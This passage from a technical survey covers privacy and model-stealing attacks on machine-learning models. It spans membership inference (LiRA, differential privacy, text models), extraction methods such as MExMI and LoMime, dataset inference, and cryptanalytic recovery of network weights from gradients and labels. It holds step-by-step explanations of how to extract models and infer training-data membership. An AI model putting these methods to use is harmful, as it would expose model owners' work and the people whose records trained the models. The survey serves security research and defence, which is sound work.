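Differential privacy, the standard defence against membership inference, limits how much any single example can influence the trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where the owner chooses $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With $\varepsilon=8$, this limit is too loose to be useful for that test, though the training may still make attacks less accurate in practice. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's effect on every training step and adds random noise.

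Xiao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that differential privacy would make membership inference less accurate and so lower the fidelity of MExMI's copies. Liu and colleagues tested DP-SGD against membership inference and extraction separately. They found that it generally reduced membership inference without much loss of model accuracy, but was not effective against extraction. DP-SGD would therefore probably remove whatever MExMI gains from membership inference, but the attacker could still carry out at least an ordinary pool-based attack.

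How much fidelity the attack would lose depends on what the filter detects. Differential privacy hides whether a particular photograph of a frog was in the training set, but it can't hide that the model sorts small photographs of animals and vehicles without making the model useless. If the filter mainly recognises suitable images, it should work almost as well on a victim trained with DP-SGD. If it detects members, most of its benefit should disappear. Running MExMI against such a victim would test both the defence and the explanation. The preliminary experiment suggests that the loss would be closer to two points than to eleven.

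### Later work

Few researchers have taken the idea further, and there appears to be no independent replication. *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (Xiao, 2025), a doctoral thesis, presents MExMI again with the same numbers and pools, and adds no control for the kind of image. It also reports that ActiveThief reached only 94.25% fidelity on a CIFAR victim even when the attacker had the victim's architecture, initial weights, training set and training settings. The set-up was not identical, but MExMI's 94.07% may be close to the most that this style of copying can achieve, which would leave a better membership filter little room to improve on it.

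Most research on combining attacks does not use membership inference to choose queries for extraction. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) studies how one attack can strengthen another, membership inference included, but excludes extraction because a successful copy turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. Other papers use the copy for membership inference. *Marich* (2023) runs membership inference on the copies to check how much they reveal about the victim's training data. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) extracts a copy first in order to test membership with fewer queries to the victim.

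## How reliable membership inference is, and what a stolen copy adds to it

An attacker who uses membership inference to choose queries needs a test that is right often enough to be useful. Published results on the reliability of these tests vary widely, partly because some models reveal more about their training data than others, and partly because the usual way of scoring the tests can fail to show when one doesn't work at all.

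### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often test a membership attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its balanced accuracy, the share it classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that an attack can beat guessing on this measure and still be unreliable at identifying members. They trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and ran the simplest attack, which labels an image a member if the model's loss on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, even though the attack should have been most accurate there. It was better at identifying non-members, as all of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members.

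Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting two rates instead. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so they set it high enough to make the false-positive rate very low, for example 0.1%, and then report the true-positive rate. The loss attack caught no members at that setting, while random flagging would catch 0.1% of them.

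Suppose a pool of 150,000 photographs contains 50,000 members. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60%. It flags 30,000 members and 40,000 non-members, so 43% of the flagged photographs are members, not much better than the 33% in the pool. Another attack flags 8.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members. At this threshold its balanced accuracy is only 54%, but it flags 4,200 members and 100 non-members, so 98% of the flagged photographs are members.

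That precision also depends on how common members are. If the pool held only 1,500 members, the more careful attack would flag 126 of them and about 149 non-members, so most of its positive results would be false.

Someone trying to show that a particular patient's record was in a hospital's training data needs a low false-positive rate. An attacker choosing which photographs to query can tolerate more false positives, because each one wastes at most one query. The careful attack's 4,300 photographs would also use only part of a budget of 16,000 queries. This attacker needs to know how many of the 16,000 top-ranked photographs are members, which neither balanced accuracy nor the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate measures.

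### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, estimates how confident the model would have been about a photograph if it had not been trained on that photograph. The attack uses this estimate to avoid mistaking easy photographs for members.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them have the photograph in their training set.
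2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability $p$ of the correct class and converts it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the shadow models trained on the photograph and another to the rest.
4. The attacker queries the victim, finds its log-odds for the photograph, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio points to membership.

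A victim model might give 99.3% to the correct class for each of two photographs, which is a log-odds of 5. One shows an ordinary cat, for which shadow models average 6 when trained without the photograph and 7 when trained with it. The other shows a cat in a strange pose, for which they average 1 without it and 5 with it. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.2, for the ordinary cat and $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, for the strange one. LiRA would call the first a probable non-member and the second a near-certain member, but the loss attack can't distinguish them because the victim's loss is the same on both.

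At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA flagged 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The older shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues flagged 0.3% and 1.6%. LiRA needed 256 shadow models, which take about 26 hours to train at six minutes each. That is feasible, but the data is harder to get, because shadow models need a good supply of labelled images like the victim's. An attacker who has those images could train a decent classifier without copying one.

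### Well-trained image classifiers reveal less

The victim models in these experiments were still very overconfident on their training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports the same attack on models trained with stronger data augmentation, dropout (switching off random units) and a heavier penalty on large weights. Some runs also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives results in per cent for LiRA with 256 shadow models.

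| Victim model | Test accuracy | Members flagged at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original training | 93.63 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.09 | 2.72 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting and pretraining | 97.00 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, original training | 69.30 | 15.79 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.24 | 3.10 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting and pretraining | 83.56 | 2.37 |
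| Traffic signs, original training | 98.69 | 0.27 |
| Traffic signs, less overfitting and pretraining | 98.94 | 0.11 |

This barely reduced the model's accuracy, and with pretraining the accuracy rose. The original CIFAR-10 model's average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only six points. With less overfitting, the loss ratio fell to 1.9. MExMI's shadow models, which had to fit their examples almost perfectly, would be poor imitations of such a victim model.

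Even these figures overstate the attack's reliability, because they rely on a threshold tuned on the victim's own members. Jebreel and Sánchez also set thresholds from the shadow models alone. On the CIFAR-10 model with less overfitting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. When 10% of the candidates were members, 91% of the flagged images were members, compared with 67% when only 1% of the candidates were. Repeated runs also flagged rather different sets of images. The ranking of images by likelihood ratio was more stable, which helps an attacker who only needs a ranking.

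### Text models

Membership signals can be strong in fine-tuned models because, as with small image classifiers, the training data is limited and training may go through it several times. On Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on AG's News, the attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identified 46.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 15.8% for an earlier method.

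The signal varies a lot with the data, however. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) includes tests of older attacks on Llama-3.2-3B. One compares the victim with a reference model that the attacker fine-tunes on other examples from the same dataset. At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack flagged 41.2% of members on a set of news articles, 14.2% on a set of medical instructions, and 1.0%, no better than guessing, on a healthcare set. The plain loss attack did better on the medical instructions (25.6%) but far worse on the news (3.4%), so an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to use.

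Membership inference barely works on the pretraining data of large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five common attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, and found that most performed close to chance. They gave two reasons. Pretraining uses so much text that the model sees each passage only about once, which leaves little room for overfitting. Members and non-members also overlap, since a news story missing from the training set may share whole sentences with one in it.

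Stronger attacks make membership inference more reliable, but only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled LiRA up to models with a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack beat chance, but in practical settings its area under the curve (AUC) stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

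Membership inference had looked much more reliable in some earlier tests because the members and non-members were different kinds of text. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before and after the model's training. Meeus and colleagues showed that on benchmarks like this, a classifier that only counts words can separate members from non-members almost perfectly without using the model. The pool of CIFAR-10 members and ImageNet non-members in the previous section has the same flaw. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using copies of open models saved partway through training. The members are texts the model had already been trained on by then, and the non-members are texts from the same source that it would be trained on later.

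A membership score must also improve an attack to be useful. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on a different kind of extraction, the recovery of training text from a language model. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of a training passage, generated 20 continuations, and ranked them by various membership scores. Ranking by likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a continuation, put the true text first 50.8% of the time. The best membership score did so 51.0% of the time. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

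Membership scores were more useful for checking whether the top-ranked continuation was real. The best score, which compares the continuation's probability with and without the opening, reached an AUC of 0.879, against 0.826 for likelihood. On two models fine-tuned on emails, the same score did better than likelihood on one (0.927 against 0.913) and worse on the other (0.871 against 0.906). Much of the apparent membership signal in this setting is therefore the model's confidence, which the attacker gets without extra work.

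These results come from a different task than copying a text model, but they suggest how much membership inference could help with copying. On a pretrained language model it is near chance, so the queries it selected would contain about the same share of members as the pool. As with images, text that resembles the training data would probably work about as well as actual members. A fine-tuned classifier is a better target, but the strongest attacks on it often need probabilities from the victim or a reference model trained on similar data. The AG's News experiment with MExMI is the main direct evidence that membership inference helps in copying one.

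### Explanations reveal membership too

Input gradients reveal training data as well as weights. For the logistic regression model, the gradient of the score is $p(1-p)\,w$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p=0.6$ and 0.0099 when $p=0.99$. If training has made the model highly confident on its training examples, their gradients will be much smaller. A service that hides its scores but shows a saliency map may therefore still reveal them.

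Shokri, Strobel and Zick found this effect in larger models in 2021. According to Oksuz and colleagues' review, the variance of the values in a gradient explanation partly separated members from non-members, and a classifier trained on the whole explanation did slightly better. Two methods that process the gradient further, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, generally leaked less. The leak also depended on overfitting, the number of inputs and the number of classes.

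Later attacks are stronger, but it's harder to say how much of their strength comes from the explanation. One attack in the review removes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A version that removed image regions without using an explanation also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the explanation doesn't account for all of the improvement.

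Benhmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods in *DeepLeak* (2026) and measured up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks had found. An explanation's sensitivity to small changes and its number of near-zero values predicted the leakage better than which method was used. Their countermeasures cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The attacks in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) also work on large pretrained models that an owner has fine-tuned, and the attacker only has to fine-tune the shadow models too.

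An extraction attacker with a gradient interface thus gets two signals from one reply. However, the attacker sees the gradient for a photograph, and so the membership signal, only after using a query on it. The attacker could use that signal to give likely members more weight when training the copy, but to choose the next query, the attacker would have to predict the victim's gradient from the copy.

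### Using the copy in place of the victim

Membership inference can itself require many queries. If a service returns only hard labels, an attacker can still infer membership by measuring how far an input must move before its label changes, since training tends to push the decision boundary away from members. One such attack needs about 10,000 queries per record. In *LoMime* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues instead use the queries to build a copy, then measure these distances on the copy without querying the service further.

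The attacker starts with a small set of records, about a tenth the size of the victim's training set, and makes variations by randomly changing some of the values. The attacker selects the variations on which the current copy is least certain, narrows them to a diverse subset, and keeps those closest to records on which the copy and victim disagree most. The victim labels these, the attacker retrains the copy, and the process repeats.

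The attack was tested on three sets of tabular data: places people had visited, shopping records and Texas hospital records. The last column gives the accuracy of the same membership attack run directly on the victim model.

| Data | Queries | Fidelity | Membership accuracy on the copy | Membership accuracy on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47.4% | 59.7% | 88.7% |
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.7% |
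| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 59.2% | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas | 10,000 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 81.0% |
| Texas | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Texas | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

Oksuz and colleagues estimate that making the copy takes as many queries as testing about 1% of the training set. For Purchase and Texas, whose victim models were each trained on 10,000 records, that is a million queries, so the copy saves queries only if the attacker wants to test more than about 100 people. For Location, where 100,000 queries were enough, the threshold is about ten people.

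The victims were also unusually easy to attack because Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted them. They were nearly 100% accurate on training records but only 54% to 66% accurate on new ones. Against such a model, an attacker who knows a record's true label can call it a member whenever the victim classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this would be right about 70% of the time on Location, 67% on Purchase and 73% on Texas, using one query per record. On Texas, the million-query copy improves on that by less than four percentage points. At low false-positive rates, where privacy attacks do the most damage, the copy's true-positive rate also stayed below the victim's.

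Still, some membership signal reached the copies through the victim's labels, even though the copies had never seen the victim's training records, apart from any in the attacker's small starting set. MExMI depends on this signal when it uses the copy to filter the pool. The LoMime figures suggest a difficulty, because the signal was weak until the copy was already good. At around 50% to 60% fidelity, membership accuracy was between 53% and 60%. An attacker would therefore have the least reliable guidance in the early rounds, before making most of its queries. This is only a reason to doubt MExMI's filtering, because tabular data may differ from photographs here and MExMI's attacker gets probabilities as well as labels.

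### What agreement between copy and victim shows

In 2023, Karmakar and Basu tested *Marich*, a query-selection method, on image and text models, again using only hard labels. They needed very few queries to make their copies. To measure how much the copies revealed about the training data, they ran the same membership attack on each copy and its victim and recorded how often the two results agreed.

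| Victim model | Queries | Copy's test accuracy (victim's) | Membership accuracy on the copy (on the victim) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 1,863 | 73.98% (90.82%) | 84.47% (87.99%) | 90.34% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8,429 | 56.11% (91.82%) | 90.40% (93.61%) | 93.84% |
| BERT, BBC News | 1,070 | 87.01% (98.65%) | 94.42% (98.61%) | 91.02% |

Karmakar and Basu call the copies "informative replicas" of the victims. The CIFAR-10 result is suspicious, because a copy that misclassifies 44% of photographs seems to identify the victim's training images almost as well as the victim does. The members and non-members came from different datasets, which probably explains the result. For the CIFAR-10 model, the members were colour photographs and the non-members were handwritten letters, and a model can respond differently to those without remembering its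 training set.

Their own results support this reading. In two attacks on a digit classifier, membership inference on the victim was 87.99% accurate when the non-members were handwritten letters and 98.02% accurate when they were CIFAR-10 photographs. The model and its training set were the same both times, so the extra ten points must reflect how unlike digits the photographs are.

High agreement also follows partly from the attack's accuracy on both models. If an attack is right 93.61% of the time on the victim and 90.40% on the copy, its two verdicts must match on at least 84% of examples. A rival method's copy of the same ResNet was only 40.66% accurate, yet the attack's verdicts on it matched those on the victim more often (95.41%) than its verdicts on Marich's more accurate copy did.

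Agreement shows that an attacker would reach similar verdicts from the copy and the victim on those examples. It doesn't show that the verdicts reflect membership, or that the copy carries information about individual training records. To show both, the test would need non-members from the same source as the members, and the copy would have to do better than an independent model trained on other data from that source. LoMime's result is harder to dismiss because each of its tests stays within one dataset, but LoMime doesn't compare the copy with an independent model.

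### Membership as a defence

The owner of a model can also use these methods to defend it. Krishna and colleagues, who attacked BERT with nonsense queries, also tried a defence they called membership classification. They trained a classifier to tell genuine examples from fake queries, using the victim model's logits and its internal representation of the text. When the classifier flags a query, the service returns a random answer, which is useless for training a copy.

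The classifier was 99.3% accurate on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another and 98.8% accurate on question answering. It also recognised random strings of words at least 99.1% of the time, though it had not been trained on them. Its accuracy fell to 87.4% on real sentence pairs with their words shuffled.

Despite its name, this defence detects whether text resembles the training data, not whether it was part of it, because Krishna and colleagues counted validation examples as genuine along with training examples. That is the sensible choice for a service whose customers all send new text, but it puts customers with unusual text at a disadvantage. The share of false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are. If one query in a hundred is an attacker's and the classifier is wrong on 0.7% of queries of either kind, about 41% of the queries it flags will come from honest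 customers.

Krishna and colleagues considered the defence inadequate against an attacker who adapts to it. The classifier detects only the kind of nonsense it was trained on, and an attacker who can easily collect real text doesn't need nonsense. Marich's attack on the BBC News model, for example, used real news articles from another collection. An attacker who chose likely training examples, as in MExMI, would look even more like a legitimate customer. Krishna and colleagues also tried a victim model that could label a question unanswerable. It did so for 97.2% of random queries, but an attacker can recognise and discard those answers.

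In 2021, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed dataset inference as a way for an owner to show, after a theft, that a suspect model derives from the owner's private training set. The owner measures how far training examples lie from the suspect model's class boundaries, does the same for examples that nobody trained on, and tests whether the two groups differ. Because a copy is trained on the original model's answers, it may show the difference even if the thief never had the training set.

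The method can work where ordinary membership inference fails, because it doesn't have to decide whether any single example was in the training data. Suppose members score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. That gap is too small to tell whether one photograph is a member. But with 5,000 photographs in each group, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/5000}=0.02$ standard deviations, so the gap is five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

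A positive result may still have nothing to do with theft. The test is sensitive enough to pick up slight differences in kind between the owner's training examples and the examples they are compared with, so the owner has to draw both from the same source. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), Szyller, Zhang and colleagues showed that the method can also wrongly flag a model trained independently on different data from the same distribution. They found that a thief could escape detection through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. False accusations are the more serious problem for an owner who wants to use the result as evidence, because the most likely suspects are competitors, who tend to have similar data.

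## Recovering a small network's weights from input gradients

Membership inference gives an attacker information about the victim model's training data, while input gradients give information about its weights. For a linear model, a single input gradient reveals all the weights.

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Milli and colleagues used this to design an algorithm that recovers networks with one hidden layer.

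### Finding the hidden units

Their network has $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

Here $A_i$ is the row of weights leading into unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight leading out of it. The unit is active where $A_i\cdot x$ is positive and contributes nothing elsewhere. The boundary between the two sides is flat, and the $h$ units' boundaries divide the input space into regions. The same units are active throughout a region, so the gradient there is constant and equals the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units. When the input crosses the boundary of unit $i$, the gradient changes by exactly $w_iA_i$, which is added if the unit becomes active and subtracted if it becomes inactive.

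The network $f(x)=2\max(x_1,0)-3\max(x_2,0)$ has two inputs and two hidden units. Both units are active at (1, 1), where the gradient is (2, −3). At (−1, 1), the first unit is inactive and the gradient is (0, −3). The difference between the gradients is (2, 0), which is the first unit's input weights, (1, 0), multiplied by its output weight, 2.

An attacker can find the boundaries by binary search. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and requests the gradient at both ends of a long segment and at its midpoint. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, the left half contains a boundary, and the attacker searches there. Otherwise the attacker searches the right half. Twenty halvings shrink the segment to a millionth of its original length, and it then very probably contains a single boundary. The gradients at its ends then differ by one unit's $w_iA_i$.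 The attacker then searches the rest of the line for the next boundary. The boundaries are flat, so a random line crosses each of them once, and a single line is enough to find all the units.

The jump doesn't show which side of the boundary is active. In the example, as $x_1$ passes zero, the slope of $2\max(x_1,0)$ rises by 2, from 0 to 2, and the slope of $2\max(-x_1,0)$ also rises by 2, from −2 to 0.

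Milli and colleagues resolve this with function values. The example has four candidate terms, $\max(2x_1,0)$, $\max(-2x_1,0)$, $\max(3x_2,0)$ and $\max(-3x_2,0)$, and $f$ is a sum of them with coefficients of 1, −1 or 0. At (1, 1) and (2, 1) only the first and third terms are non-zero, and $f$ equals −1 and 1. If $s_1$ and $s_3$ are their coefficients, then

$$2s_1+3s_3=-1,\qquad 4s_1+3s_3=1,$$

so $s_1=1$ and $s_3=-1$. At the opposite points, (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), $f$ is zero, so the other two coefficients are zero and the attacker has the whole function. A network with $h$ hidden units needs $2h$ such values. The attacker could even compute them from gradients already requested, because in a network without added constants $f(x)=x\cdot\nabla f(x)$. At (1, 1), for instance, that product is 2 − 3 = −1.

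### The theorem and its assumptions

Milli and colleagues prove that, for any chosen failure probability $\delta$, this algorithm recovers a function identical to $f$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, using on the order of $h\log(h/\delta)$ queries. If it fails, it reports the failure. The bound doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$, so at twenty halvings per unit, recovering a network with 100 hidden units takes about 2,000 gradients whether it has 100 inputs or 100,000.

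No method could use far fewer gradients, because the network has $dh+h$ parameters and each gradient contains $d$ numbers. Any attacker therefore needs at least about $h$ gradients. An attacker who receives only function values gets one number per query and needs on the order of $dh$ queries.

The theorem assumes that the rows $A_1,\dots,A_h$ are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the number of hidden units $h$ to be no larger than the number of inputs $d$. The binary search depends on this assumption because it ensures that any two regions along the line have different gradients, so comparing the gradients at two points always shows whether a boundary lies between them.

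Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example of what can happen otherwise. Their network has one input and three hidden units:

$$F(x)=\max(x-a,0)+\max(x-a-\delta,0)-\max(2x-2a-\delta,0).$$

(Here $\delta$ is a width, not a probability.) The three terms cancel everywhere except between $a$ and $a+\delta$, where the function has a small bump. The gradient is zero at both ends of the line and almost certainly zero at the midpoint, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the bump. If the line has length 1 and the bump has width 0.001, the attacker needs about a thousand evenly spaced queries to be sure of hitting it. Requesting gradients instead of function values would not help.

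Chen and colleagues call the independence assumption strong and point out that it fails for networks with more hidden units than inputs. Their algorithm works for any network with one hidden layer, uses only function values, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It guarantees a small average error on random inputs rather than an identical function, because a cluster of nearly identical units can be impossible to separate in a limited number of queries. The algorithm replaces each such cluster with a few representative units.

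Independence is usually a safe assumption for the image classifiers in this literature. A network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel digits has 784 inputs, and most of the attacks below target first layers with far fewer units.

The theorem also leaves out bias terms, the constants a network adds to each unit's input. This matters less, because an attacker who knows a row $A_i$ and a point $x$ on its boundary can compute the constant as $-A_i\cdot x$. The requirement for exact gradients is harder to meet. Many explanation tools average gradients over nearby inputs, which turns each jump into a gradual slope, or show only absolute values, which removes the signs. The algorithm as written would not work on either. However, Milli and colleagues found that averaging did little to protect larger networks from a cruder attack that trains a copy on gradients.

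### Are gradients $d$ times more powerful?

Using $h$ gradient queries instead of $dh$ function queries reduces the number of requests by a factor of $d$, but gives no advantage in the amount of numbers the attacker must receive. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden units has 25,120 parameters in the form above. Thirty-two gradients contain 25,088 numbers, and an attacker with only function values needs about as many, received one at a time.

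An attacker with exact scores can also compute a gradient from function queries, using the finite differences described earlier. For a ReLU network, this gives the exact gradient when all the queried points lie in the same region. In the example, $f(1,1)=-1$, $f(1.1,1)=-0.8$ and $f(1,1.1)=-1.3$. These three points lie in the same region, so dividing the two changes by the step of 0.1 gives the exact gradient, (2, −3). Milli and colleagues prove that if the step is small enough, this works throughout the algorithm with high probability, using on the order of $dh\log(h/\delta)$ function queries in total.

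Jagielski and colleagues made this practical for networks with one hidden layer and bias terms, assuming the service returns logits with 64-bit precision. They also replaced most of the binary search with a shortcut. The attacker measures the slope at each end of a segment, calculates where the two straight lines would meet, and queries that point. If the output matches the prediction, that point is the segment's only bend. In the example, the output along the line $(t,1)$ is −3 with slope 0 at $t=-1$, and 1 with slope 2 at $t=2$. The two lines meet at $t=0$ with a predicted output of −3, which matches $f(0,1)$. The attacker locates the boundary with five queries instead of twenty halvings.

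Their attack finds which side of a hidden unit's boundary is active by changing the input in a way that affects only that unit. The attacker can find such a change because the network has fewer hidden units than inputs. From a point where the unit receives zero, the change alters the output only if it moves the input towards the active side.

On networks trained to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack used about 12 queries per parameter, or 150,000 for 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for 100,000. Fidelity was 100% on the smaller networks and 99.98% at 100,000 parameters, where the copy disagreed with the original on two of 10,000 test images. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a single wrong weight could corrupt a unit's bias and therefore every output, which reduced fidelity to 80% in the worst case. Holding the recovered first-layer weights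 constant and training the remaining values raised that copy's fidelity to 99.75%. The same combination copied a network with 400,000 parameters at 99.31% fidelity, using 4.8 million queries.

These figures allow a rough check on the theory. The 100,000-parameter network had 128 hidden units, so Milli and colleagues' algorithm would need about 2,600 gradients if it took twenty halvings per unit. The attack without gradients used about 470 times as many queries, the same order of magnitude as $d=784$.

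How much that saving matters depends on the service's prices and query limits. At a hundredth of a cent per query, 1.2 million function queries cost 120 dollars and 2,600 gradients cost 26 cents, if the owner charges the same for both. At ten queries a second, the attack using function queries takes a day and a half and the one using gradients takes under five minutes, so a strict query limit could stop the first but not the second. The difference would matter little for a model with twenty inputs, and charging for each number returned would remove the price difference. The owner would still do less computation by returning gradients, because backpropagation, the standard way of computing them, produces all $d$ entries with about as much computation as a few predictions, whereas finite differences require running the model $d+1$ times.

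When a service rounds its scores, returned gradients become much more valuable to an attacker, who would otherwise have to estimate them by finite differences. Suppose the service rounds scores to three decimals and the attacker uses a step of 0.01. Each score may be off by up to 0.0005, so the difference between two scores may be off by 0.001, and dividing by the step turns that into an error of up to 0.1 in the gradient. A larger step reduces this error but is more likely to cross a boundary, and a smaller step may leave the rounded score unchanged. If the service computes the gradient itself, neither problem arises, even if it rounds the gradient to three decimals. Finite differences fail entirely when the service returns only hard labels. They also fail for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount.

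### Deeper networks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the method to several hidden layers by treating extraction as code-breaking. A block cipher, like a neural network, alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones, and cryptanalysts attack it by comparing its outputs on slightly different inputs. The attacker recovers the network's first layer in the same way, calculates that layer's outputs locally, and then attacks the second layer as if it were the first.

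Peeling away layers is difficult because a bend in the output can come from a unit in any layer. The attacker runs the first-layer calculation on every bend and keeps the rows that repeat, since bends from the same first-layer unit all give the same row, while bends from deeper units give rows that match no others. In later layers, the attacker can no longer choose a unit's inputs freely, and about half of those inputs are zero at any given point. Each bend therefore yields only part of a row, and the attacker must combine several overlapping parts to recover the whole row.

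Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third layer unrecoverable. They therefore added a step that refines each layer before moving on to the next. With this step, they recovered a 100,480-parameter network with one hidden layer from 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about $3\times10^{-8}$. A network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units took about 370,000 queries.

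Earlier attacks had no efficient general way to decide which side of each unit's boundary was active, so in most deeper layers they had to try every combination. This is feasible for ten units (1,024 combinations) but not for 256. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the exhaustive search with a statistical test. The attacker starts on a unit's boundary and makes a small change to the input that affects this unit much more than the others, then makes the opposite change. The output usually changes more on the active side. With 200 starting points per unit, plus separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, they found the active sides of all 2,048 units in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The computation took 32 minutes on 256 processor cores.

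That experiment assumed that the attacker had already recovered every row up to its sign, so it did not demonstrate the complete theft of a 1.2-million-parameter network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method could not recover every row beyond about the third hidden layer. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 units, the best earlier attack found only six of the 16 units in the fourth layer after 36 hours, even when given the first three layers.

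Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The equations for a deep unit often don't contain enough independent information to determine its row, and bends from later layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they carried out complete attacks on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. The attack took roughly 300 million queries on the network trained on MNIST and roughly 930 million on the one trained on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network has only about 6,700 weights, so the attack used about 44,000 queries per weight, compared with 12 per parameter for a single hidden layer.

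The copies were also incomplete. Liu and colleagues recovered over 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affected it for about a quarter of the test inputs. On the rest, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's. The test inputs were random points with values between -1,000 and 1,000, so the fraction affected could be quite different for real images. The attack on a network with eight layers of 16 units stopped at the seventh layer. They name floating-point error as the main obstacle to recovering deeper layers.

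### When the service returns only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't observe the bends directly, because the label stays the same throughout most of the input space. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes, and its shape depends on the weights. Suppose the service answers "yes" when the example function is above −1. The decision boundary is then the horizontal line $x_2=1/3$ for negative $x_1$ and the sloping line $x_2=(1+2x_1)/3$ for positive $x_1$. It bends at $x_1=0$, where the first unit becomes active.

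The decision boundary is perpendicular to (0, −3) on the left of the bend and to (2, −3) on the right. These are the two gradients from before, but the attacker can learn only their directions from labels, not their lengths. The attacker therefore can't subtract one from the other to get a unit's row and has to combine many bends from the same unit.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack of this kind and reports that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, the networks in that first attack never had more than four hidden units. Parameter counts can be misleading in this field because most of the parameters in these networks connect the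 inputs to the first layer.

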